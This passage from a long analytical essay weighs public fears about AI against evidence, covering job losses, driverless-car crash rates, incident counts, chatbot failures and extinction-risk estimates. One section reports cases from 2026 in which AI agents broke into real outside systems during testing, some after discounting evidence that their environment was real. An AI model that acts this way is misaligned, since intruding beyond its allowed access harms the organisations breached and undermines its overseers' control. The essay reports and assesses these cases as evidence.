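Non-users put their risk at 18% on average, and users put theirs at 25%. But 53% of non-users answered below 5%, so the other 47% must have averaged between 33% and 38%. The typical non-user therefore sees very little risk, while a large minority see a serious one. Some of that minority may be unsure rather than afraid, because uncertain people tend to shift small estimates toward the middle of the scale. The typical non-user's low estimate fits the Boston Fed's survey, in which only 10% of workers were concerned about losing their own job to AI.

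The paper is unclear about how 20% compares with the ordinary risk of losing a job. In its introduction, workers estimate their risk of losing a job for any reason at 16% to 18% a year. In a later passage, their estimate for 2024 is 13%, compared with an actual rate of 16% from a government survey. The conclusion describes 20% as slightly higher than the actual two-year rate from all causes.

That last comparison is probably wrong. If 16% of workers lose a job each year and the two years are independent, 29% lose one within two years (1 − 0.84²). The two-year rate could be below 20% only if most people who lost a job in the second year had also lost one in the first. It is fairer to compare yearly figures, which are 10.6% for AI and 13% to 18% for all causes. Workers' fear of AI is then smaller than their total fear of job loss, though AI would still account for roughly 60% to 80% of it,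 a remarkably large share for a single cause.

### Have the fears been tested?

The workers' two-year forecasts cannot be tested yet. The earliest cover a period that ends in 2027, and those made in March 2026 run to March 2028. The job postings that Hartley and colleagues analysed stop in February 2025, before most of the survey took place. Their data can show that AI had not caused mass displacement by then, but not that workers were wrong to expect it.

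The statistical test also compares occupations only with one another, so it might not have detected the job losses workers feared even if every worker's estimate had been exactly right. Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21%, and those in less exposed occupations put it at 16%. Over 24 months, those risks come to about 0.98% and 0.72% a month, a difference of roughly 0.25 points. The confidence interval for the effect on unemployment extends beyond that, to 0.37 points for a ten-point difference in AI use.

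National totals are a better check. A 20% risk over two years would add about 0.9 percentage points to the roughly 1.1% of workers who become unemployed each month, nearly doubling that share. There is no sign of this. The official unemployment rate was 4.1% in July 2026, according to *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026).

One of the paper's results does suggest harm. When Hartley and colleagues replaced their exposure score with one that the AI company Anthropic built largely from observed use of AI, job postings fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted AI use, a result unlikely to be due to chance. They discount it because the cuts in hiring may cause the AI use, as struggling firms push their staff to use AI. This worry is reasonable, but their conclusion goes too far in saying that the null results hold under an alternative exposure measure, which is true of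 layoffs but not of postings.

Hartley's later summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026), more cautiously describes large-scale disruption as "not yet visible". The paper also acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish workers who correctly foresee displacement from workers who misread their own experience with AI.

### People who use AI more are more afraid

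People who use AI more at work think they are more likely to lose their job to it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this fear came from ignorance about AI. Among people who use AI at work, each extra ten hours of use a week is associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing their job to it. This held when Hartley and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupation and of similar age, education, race and gender.

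Fear also seems to depend on what people use AI for. Hartley and colleagues split users at the median level of fear and compared their tasks. In the more fearful half, 34% used AI for writing, compared with 49% in the less fearful half. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming (17% against 13%) and for designing technology (19% against 13%). The researchers suggest that people see AI as a helper when it drafts their emails, but see it as doing the core of their job when they watch it write working code.

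This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation. A programmer may use AI for many hours because their employer is cutting costs, and may fear losing their job for the same reason. People who already expect AI to replace them may also practise with it more.

So far, the workers who use AI least have lost their jobs more often. James and Pendell report that 62% of laid-off workers in Gallup's February 2026 survey used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of employed workers. The gap was widest in the technology industry. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* puts the predicted chance of being out of work after a layoff at 18% for tech workers who used AI less than monthly and 6% for the rest. The most frightened workers are therefore not currently those most at risk, though this doesn't prove that using AI protects anyone, since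 firms may give the newest tools to the staff they most want to keep.

### Few workers say they have lost a job to AI

Gallup asked 660 people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words, and 1%, or about seven people, named AI or automation. James and Pendell note that many others mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, which AI could have prompted without the worker knowing.

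In Dixon's survey of 1,250 employed adults, 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

The two surveys agree less than they seem to. US employers made 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, and at that monthly rate there would have been about 80 million since the start of 2023. If 3% of roughly 160 million workers lost a job to AI, that would be nearly 5 million people, or about 6% of that total, which is six times Gallup's figure. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. Dixon asked respondents directly whether they had lost a job because of AI, and people find it easier to agree with a suggested cause than to think of it unprompted.

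Even Dixon's higher figure comes to less than 1% of workers a year, so the pace would have to rise more than tenfold to match the 10.6% a year that workers predict. His survey left out the unemployed, but adding them could not close a gap of that size.

Employers have overestimated AI's effect too. In McKinsey's surveys, the share who said AI had reduced their head count was less than half the share who had expected it a year earlier. Two thirds of respondents in 2026 said AI had caused little or no change in employment. Still, 39% now expect AI to reduce head count over the next year, up from 32%. These respondents can see their own firms' budgets, so unfamiliarity with business cannot fully explain why people expect job losses too soon.

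### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company, to track a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure.

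They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). This shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

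The type of AI use also mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted requests to Anthropic's chatbot Claude into those that hand over a task and those that help a person do it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps. Rising interest rates or a slump in the technology industry would not obviously produce this pattern, and the gap barely changed when the researchers adjusted for interest rates or left out the technology industry.

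Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Three results in their paper give reason for caution.

Accounting for education shrinks the gap. In a version of the analysis that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the figure to 9 points, which was barely distinguishable from chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt recent graduates. Or AI may replace the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a job, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

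Exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. They boomed during the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but by November 2022 they had fallen back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 level. They have since dropped another 17 points. If firms were only undoing their pandemic hiring, the fall should have stopped at that earlier level.

Finally, the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the payroll records but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The payroll sample leans towards larger firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period, so some young people may have gone to work for smaller or newer ones. In professional, information and financial services, however,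 the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. Those industries employ many of the office workers people have in mind when they talk about AI taking jobs.

### Why layoffs may be the wrong thing to count

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not from more workers in exposed occupations leaving or losing their jobs. Separations have fallen since 2022 in all age groups.

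For example, suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and each year a fifth of them move on to something better. The firm normally hires 20 replacements, but after buying an AI system it hires only 12 a year. The number of analysts falls to 92 after one year, about 86 after two and about 80 after three, so about a fifth of the jobs have gone without any layoffs.

Most of the evidence against the public's fears would not show this. The firm would add nothing to the official count of layoffs. Gallup would find no laid-off analysts to interview, and nobody could truthfully tell Dixon that they had lost a job there because of AI. Hartley and colleagues' data on separations would not show the change either. Their data on job postings could, but those data end in February 2025 and combine junior and senior positions.

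Unemployment figures can reflect a fall in hiring even when job losses don't rise. If a share s of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at s ÷ (s + f). With s at 1.1% and f at 25%, the rate is 4.2%. If f falls to 20% and s stays the same, the rate rises to 5.2%.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed analysis, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are not leaving their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. At the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) also found, in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, that the chance of finding a job had fallen most in highly exposed occupations. In a companion article,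 *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less exposed workers account for about half of the decline in job-finding rates since mid-2023. AI therefore can't be the only cause, and they call it important but not dominant.

Even the unemployment rate misses some of these people. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work isn't counted as unemployed. The Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labour force, for example from college. Layoffs played little part, and the bank estimated that the effect on overall unemployment was slight.

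Another approach is to compare current employment with its past trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded. They estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if these jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Entry-level jobs have also become a smaller share of postings in industries that use AI widely, but not in the economy as a whole.

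The figure of 1.5 million depends heavily on the trend line. If white-collar jobs would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, the expected total would now be about 0.7 million lower, and the shortfall would shrink by nearly half. The fall of 700,000 is a count, so it doesn't depend on the trend line. We can't tell the cause from either figure. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible explanations.

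### No spike for the class of 2026

If AI is making it harder for young workers to find jobs, new graduates should be among the first affected. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

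Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment, either on its own or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to AI exposure or to remote work, and found some evidence of a link with remote work.

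This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring, but weaker evidence against a slow decline, because a survey of a limited number of recent graduates can miss a change of about a percentage point. The survey also wouldn't show whether graduates had settled for worse jobs than they trained for.

In an October 2026 update to its analysis, Yale's Budget Lab also found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment across the whole workforce, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The original version, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, measured how the labour market had changed since ChatGPT appeared.

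This is consistent with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, and just over half of them started out in the exposed occupations. The shortfall among this exposed group is therefore only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. A shortfall that small could easily go unnoticed in an analysis of the entire workforce, particularly if older workers are doing well.

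Software development is among the work most exposed to AI, yet a brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that online postings for developers grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. This is evidence against the idea that AI is reducing hiring across exposed jobs in general, though firms may be hiring more developers while being choosier about beginners.

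Young people's job prospects have also worsened for reasons other than AI. Kaymak's earlier research found that college graduates' advantage over high school graduates in finding work has been shrinking since about 2000, Business Journal Daily reports. In an analysis described by CIO Dive, the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens emphasise that, more recently, firms have been keeping their staff but hiring few new people, which hurts those who don't yet have a job. The employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable fall among older workers. Rodgers and Kassens think AI plays a narrow part in this.

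### Which beliefs fit the evidence?

The belief that AI has already put a large share of Americans out of work is wrong. Researchers who disagree on most other points agree on this, and even the payroll study that found harm to young workers shows total employment rising. It is unclear how many people hold this belief, because pollsters mostly ask about the future and the Philadelphia Fed's question about the present was too vague to measure it.

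The forecasts remain untested, but employers' forecasts for a single year were too high, which is a reason to doubt workers' estimate for two years. The calm job market of 2023 to 2025 is also a poor guide to 2028, because AI has improved greatly and many firms adopted it only recently. In Texas, two thirds of firms reported using AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier (Smith 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*). Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect on graduates to be detectable.

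Evidence is growing for one fear, that AI is making it harder for young people to start careers in exposed occupations. The payroll gap has widened for more than three years, and analysts at several regional Federal Reserve banks have found related signs in other data. In a second article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) points to evidence that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. AI's share of the damage is still disputed, and graduate unemployment has not spiked, which suggests that the effect is modest so far.

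This makes the growing pessimism of young adults look less like a misperception. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce jobs jumped in the same year that the payroll gap for workers their age grew from 15% to 19%. Pessimism also rose among people aged 45 to 59, but without clear job losses to match. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49, and workers over 50 showed no clear losses from exposure. The older group may still turn out to be right, because Gallup asked them about the number of jobs in the country, not their own jobs.

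## Are people wrong about how dangerous AI is?

Researchers can most easily check people's beliefs about AI's ordinary dangers, such as car crashes, because they can count how often these have happened. Other dangers, such as human extinction, have never happened, so no record can show how likely they are.

### Driverless cars

*How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (YouGov, November 2026) found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Americans feel much the same. In a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

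Unease about self-driving cars is a feeling, so crash records can't prove it wrong, and it may not even be about crashes. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) came closer to a question that can be checked against crash records when it asked 1,112 Americans from an opt-in panel in May which kind of car is safer.

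| Which is safer? | Human-driven | Driverless | No difference or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ride in now, compared with an average driver | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| To ride in now, compared with the respondent's own driving | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| To meet at a pedestrian crossing now | 61% | 11% | 27% |
| To ride in 50 years from now | 34% | 30% | 36% |

The most detailed evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo analysed the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

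Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. It raised the human crash rate to include the 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that it assumed go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the difference would be 74%, which is still large. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurance company Swiss Re.

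The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction in this second kind of crash was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars had 4% more of these crashes than human drivers.

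This check is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. The researchers also had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They kept about 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and dropped the rest as too minor. A stricter or looser rule would have changed the result, though probably not enough to eliminate a 68% gap.

Both analyses count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data were rear-end collisions. Smart Cities Dive reports that IIHS found Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In many of the remaining injury crashes, therefore, a person probably drove into a Waymo.

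Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars covered. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% figure is not evidence about driving at high speed.

That gap mattered in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops'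 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). These events are good reasons for caution about freeways and roadworks, but they don't invalidate the evidence from city streets, where the cars kept running.

On those streets, people who think an average driver is safer than a Waymo are wrong. It is harder to tell whether people who trust their own driving more than a Waymo are wrong. To match Waymo's record, a driver would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver there. Some sober, careful drivers may manage that, but probably not 72% of people.

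However, YouGov asked about "a driverless car", not about Waymo. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies because they don't publish how far their cars drive. If a respondent was thinking of another company's car, or of a snowy country road, nobody can tell whether their answer was right.

### Are driverless cars getting safer?

YouGov also asked how the safety of driverless cars had changed over the past five years. 38% of respondents thought they were safer, 22% thought they were less safe and 17% thought they were equally safe. These answers are hard to check, because very few driverless cars carried passengers in 2021 and no good measurement exists for that year. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the years up to 2024, and Waymo found 82% fewer for the whole period up to mid-2026. The methods differ, and the later figure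 includes the earlier miles, but Waymo's advantage seems to have been large throughout. The data don't support the answer "less safe", but "equally safe" may be as accurate as "safer".

Someone who judged the trend in driverless car safety by the number of crashes would probably get it wrong. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the four years to the end of 2024, and about 221 million in the next 18 months. At a steady rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 34 injury crashes in the first period and 148 in the second. There would be far more crashes in the news even though the cars were no more dangerous. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, warns in Smart Cities Dive against overreacting to "a single viral video".

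Survey results conflict on whether the public is becoming more accepting of driverless cars. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years but more comfortable with fully automated trains. But in YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, the share who thought widespread use of driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries fell from 42% in an earlier edition to 34% in May 2026, while the share who thought it would reduce them rose from 16% to 21%. The wording of the question also matters. Gizmodo reports a Gallup finding that just 6% of Americans thought roads would be safer if every vehicle were fully driverless, a much more extreme change than widespread use.

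Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in early 2026. About 72% of those who had ridden in a driverless car would feel comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. The ride may have made some people less afraid, but frightened people are also less likely to take one. Only an experiment that offered rides at random could separate these two explanations.

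Three quarters of the public want to be able to take over a self-driving car if something goes wrong, and people who have never ridden in one are just as likely to want this as people who have. People can want this control even if they accept every figure in Waymo's analysis.

### Counting AI incidents

Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate because they know how many miles its cars drove. For most other uses of AI, nobody has a comparable measure of use, and public discussion relies on counts of incidents.

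Several organisations compile these counts, mostly from news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups articles about the same event and uses AI to help classify each event. An event gets into such a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and brings it to a journalist's attention. The resulting article must then be found and classified as describing an incident. Events can be missed at every step, especially if they happen to people whom journalists rarely cover.

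It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The OECD's entry *AI-Generated Disinformation Threatens Democracies, Study Finds* is about a study in which the fact-checking organisation Agência Lupa analysed 1,294 fact-checks. According to the AI-generated explanation attached to the entry, the monitor lists it as an incident because the study documents harm that has already happened. This single entry covers many separate cases, some of which journalists had probably already reported, while another entry might concern one person and one bad answer from a chatbot.

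Even a perfect list of incidents would not be a measure of how dangerous AI is to use. The number of recorded incidents is

incidents recorded = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If recorded incidents double while use triples, and the share recorded stays the same, harms per use fall by a third (2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67). If journalists also become more alert and the share recorded rises by half, harms per use fall by more than half (2 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.44). Recorded incidents can also understate a rise in harm. If editors tire of stories about chatbots and the share recorded halves, the number of people harmed can double while the count stays flat.

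The relevant figure depends on the decision. A person choosing whether to use a chatbot should consider harms per use, while a government deciding how many investigators to hire should consider total harm, which doubles in the first example even as each use becomes safer. So people may be right both that AI is doing more harm than it did two years ago and that it has become safer to use.

### When new events justify more concern

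A single case can refute the belief that something never happens, even if we don't know how often it happens. For example, leading AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for health data, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Google and Meta confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's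 *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

Worries about AI agents getting out of their test environments no longer rest only on thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations, as a sceptic could reasonably have said a few years ago. Sceptics who became more worried after these disclosures were learning from evidence, and people who had worried all along were right that it could happen.

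The disclosures are weaker evidence about worse outcomes. Human mistakes contributed to Anthropic's cases, and the company found that its models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt to hide it. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the breach there minor but the incident completely unacceptable. We also can't tell from the number of cases how often agents intrude, because companies can report only the intrusions they notice, and outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents carried out.

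### The failures people notice and miss

Most people encounter AI's dangers in a less dramatic form, as chatbot mistakes. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of failure people know about. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on publicly reported incidents, and asked eight specialists to check which of 12 types of failure each scenario illustrated. They then randomly assigned scenarios to 960 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for research studies.

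Some of the failures are easy to see. In one scenario, Waso wrongly replies that no African country has a name beginning with K. In another, a user asks for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests one with a cereal that contains nuts. Other failures begin during development. A student researching a current event receives long passages from a paywalled news article. Someone looking for fun places to visit receives an address along with a real person's name, email address and phone number. These answers suggest that the developers collected data they should not have used.

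Li and colleagues found that participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that come from how developers design and release a system, including how they collect data. They conclude that someone can be good at using these tools without knowing about the harmful ways companies develop them.

The availability heuristic would produce this pattern. Users who spot a false answer have a clear example to remember, but when a chatbot gives them a paragraph from a paywalled article, they see only a helpful answer. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which people rated most risks from chatbots as unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. People expect to see both of these for themselves.

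The public's errors about AI's dangers are not all a matter of overestimating them. But failing to think of data collection when reading about a chatbot is not the same as estimating that data problems are rare. People recruited through Prolific may also know more about technology than most Americans, in which case the general public would miss even more risks.

If people judge the safety of chatbots by the errors they can see, better chatbots could falsely reassure them. A new model that makes half as many factual mistakes will seem safer, even if its developers collected the training data in the same way.

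### Concern about human survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. He concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

That is a fair reading, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is. The words "could potentially" allow for a very small chance, and respondents are asked only how concerned they are. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to an expected loss of 80 million lives, so someone can consistently be very concerned while thinking AI will almost certainly not kill everyone. Asking for a percentage would help, but uncertain people tend to overstate small probabilities, so a typical answer of 9% might express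 a belief closer to 1%.

Experts' percentage estimates of AI risk vary widely. In the most recent large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could see one another's reasons and revise their estimates. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate was at least 10%.

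Saeri and colleagues defined a "catastrophe" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack but no deaths could therefore give a high number, so these figures can't be used as estimates of extinction risk.

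The estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. This is partly because the risks overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Experts may also hedge small probabilities upwards, as the public does. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

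Estimates of extinction itself are lower. Saeri and colleagues cite a risk of roughly 3% this century, the median estimate among AI specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters who also debated such risks there gave a median of 0.38%. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in 2023 a slightly broader question, about the chance of either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

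| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No fixed date | 5% (median) |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
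| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The two medians from the tournament differ by a factor of eight, although both groups had months to persuade each other. There is no ground truth to show which is closer. Superforecasters have the better record on geopolitical questions, but they underestimated recent AI progress about as badly as the public did, which may partly explain their low figure. Selection may skew the specialists' figure in either direction, because how worried people are about AI can affect whether they enter the field and whether they stay. All the estimates of extinction risk predate the events of 2026.

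None of this shows that the 73% are wrong. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives, which is enough to concern a reasonable person. The remaining respondents haven't made a factual error either, because how much to worry about a given risk is a value judgment. Only people who consider extinction impossible or nearly certain would disagree with the experts, and Quinnipiac's question doesn't measure either belief.

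### Haven't people always feared new technology?

Many people who dismiss these fears appeal to history. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. He did not claim that a panic proves there is nothing to worry about, but others go further. Their argument runs like this:

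1. People have feared that many earlier technologies would lead to disaster.
2. Those fears nearly always turned out to be exaggerated.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that determine whether such fears come true.
4. Therefore, fears of disaster from AI are probably exaggerated too.

The argument's form is sensible, and its first premise is plainly true. The problems are its claims that past fears were nearly always exaggerated and that AI is like the technologies people feared.

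As with Gapminder's quiz, whether past fears seem exaggerated depends on who picks the cases. Writers who collect old panics naturally choose the funniest, such as the fear that train journeys would damage passengers' minds. But people should have heeded other warnings. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers. Public-health scientists warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the United States did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996. Both substances went on to kill enormous numbers of people.

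A fair comparison would also match fears about AI with past fears of the same kind. Most old panics were about morals, manners or health, and few involved specialists who warned that their own invention might end humanity. The closest comparisons are probably nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Neither has caused a disaster on that scale, but few people who study them would call the danger imaginary.

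Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Someone who remembers only the frightening headlines may think it was a false alarm. Expert forecasts about AI also depend on what people do to prevent harm. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume that governments and companies would take practical safety measures, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. If people take those measures and nothing terrible happens, the higher forecasts will not have been wrong.

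Prevention can't explain every case where a predicted disaster didn't happen, though. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent huge sums to stop computers from failing when the date changed. Some countries, such as Italy, did far less than the United States and still had few serious problems, so at least part of the alarm seems to have been exaggerated.

The risk of events that can happen only once is also hard to judge. People can learn how dangerous cars are by counting crashes, but they can't learn how dangerous an extinction-level technology is by counting past human extinctions, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence that the risks were small. It is still some evidence, because humanity was more likely to survive if they were.

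Humanity has survived every technology that people feared might end it, but this record is only weak evidence that AI is safe. Even if there were 20 such technologies, which is a generous count, and each had carried a 5% risk, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Surviving 20 technologies is therefore good evidence against a 50% risk per technology, but poor evidence against a risk of 3% or 5%, which is what many AI specialists estimate for AI.

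Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that disasters short of extinction leave survivors who can record them. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, history should contain many accidents that killed a tenth of the world's population, or at least a hundredth, but it contains none. This suggests that the risk from a typical technology is very small.

They can add that alarms are too common to tell us much about danger. Suppose that one new technology in 100 could cause a global catastrophe, and that people always raise the alarm about it. If they also raise the alarm about 80% of the harmless ones, an alarm should raise our estimate of the danger only from 1% to about 1.2%. On this view, the fact that many people are worried about AI is almost no evidence that it is dangerous, so they must point to something about AI itself.

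The reply is strong against general anxiety about AI but weaker against specialists' warnings. If specialists raise a serious alarm about only 5% of harmless technologies, and about every dangerous one, the same calculation raises the estimate from 1% to about 17%. Defenders of the reply can answer that AI companies gain from making their products sound powerful, and that the field attracts people who were already worried. Both points lower the figure, though it's hard to say by how much.

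AI may also differ from earlier technologies in ways that affect its risk. The most worrying forecasts are about systems that pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend, which a train cannot do. In 2026, agents did this on a small scale when they broke into real systems during tests. The long record of false alarms is a reason to start with a low estimate of the risk from AI, but not to keep it low despite evidence like this.

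## Is the threat of AI misinformation overestimated?

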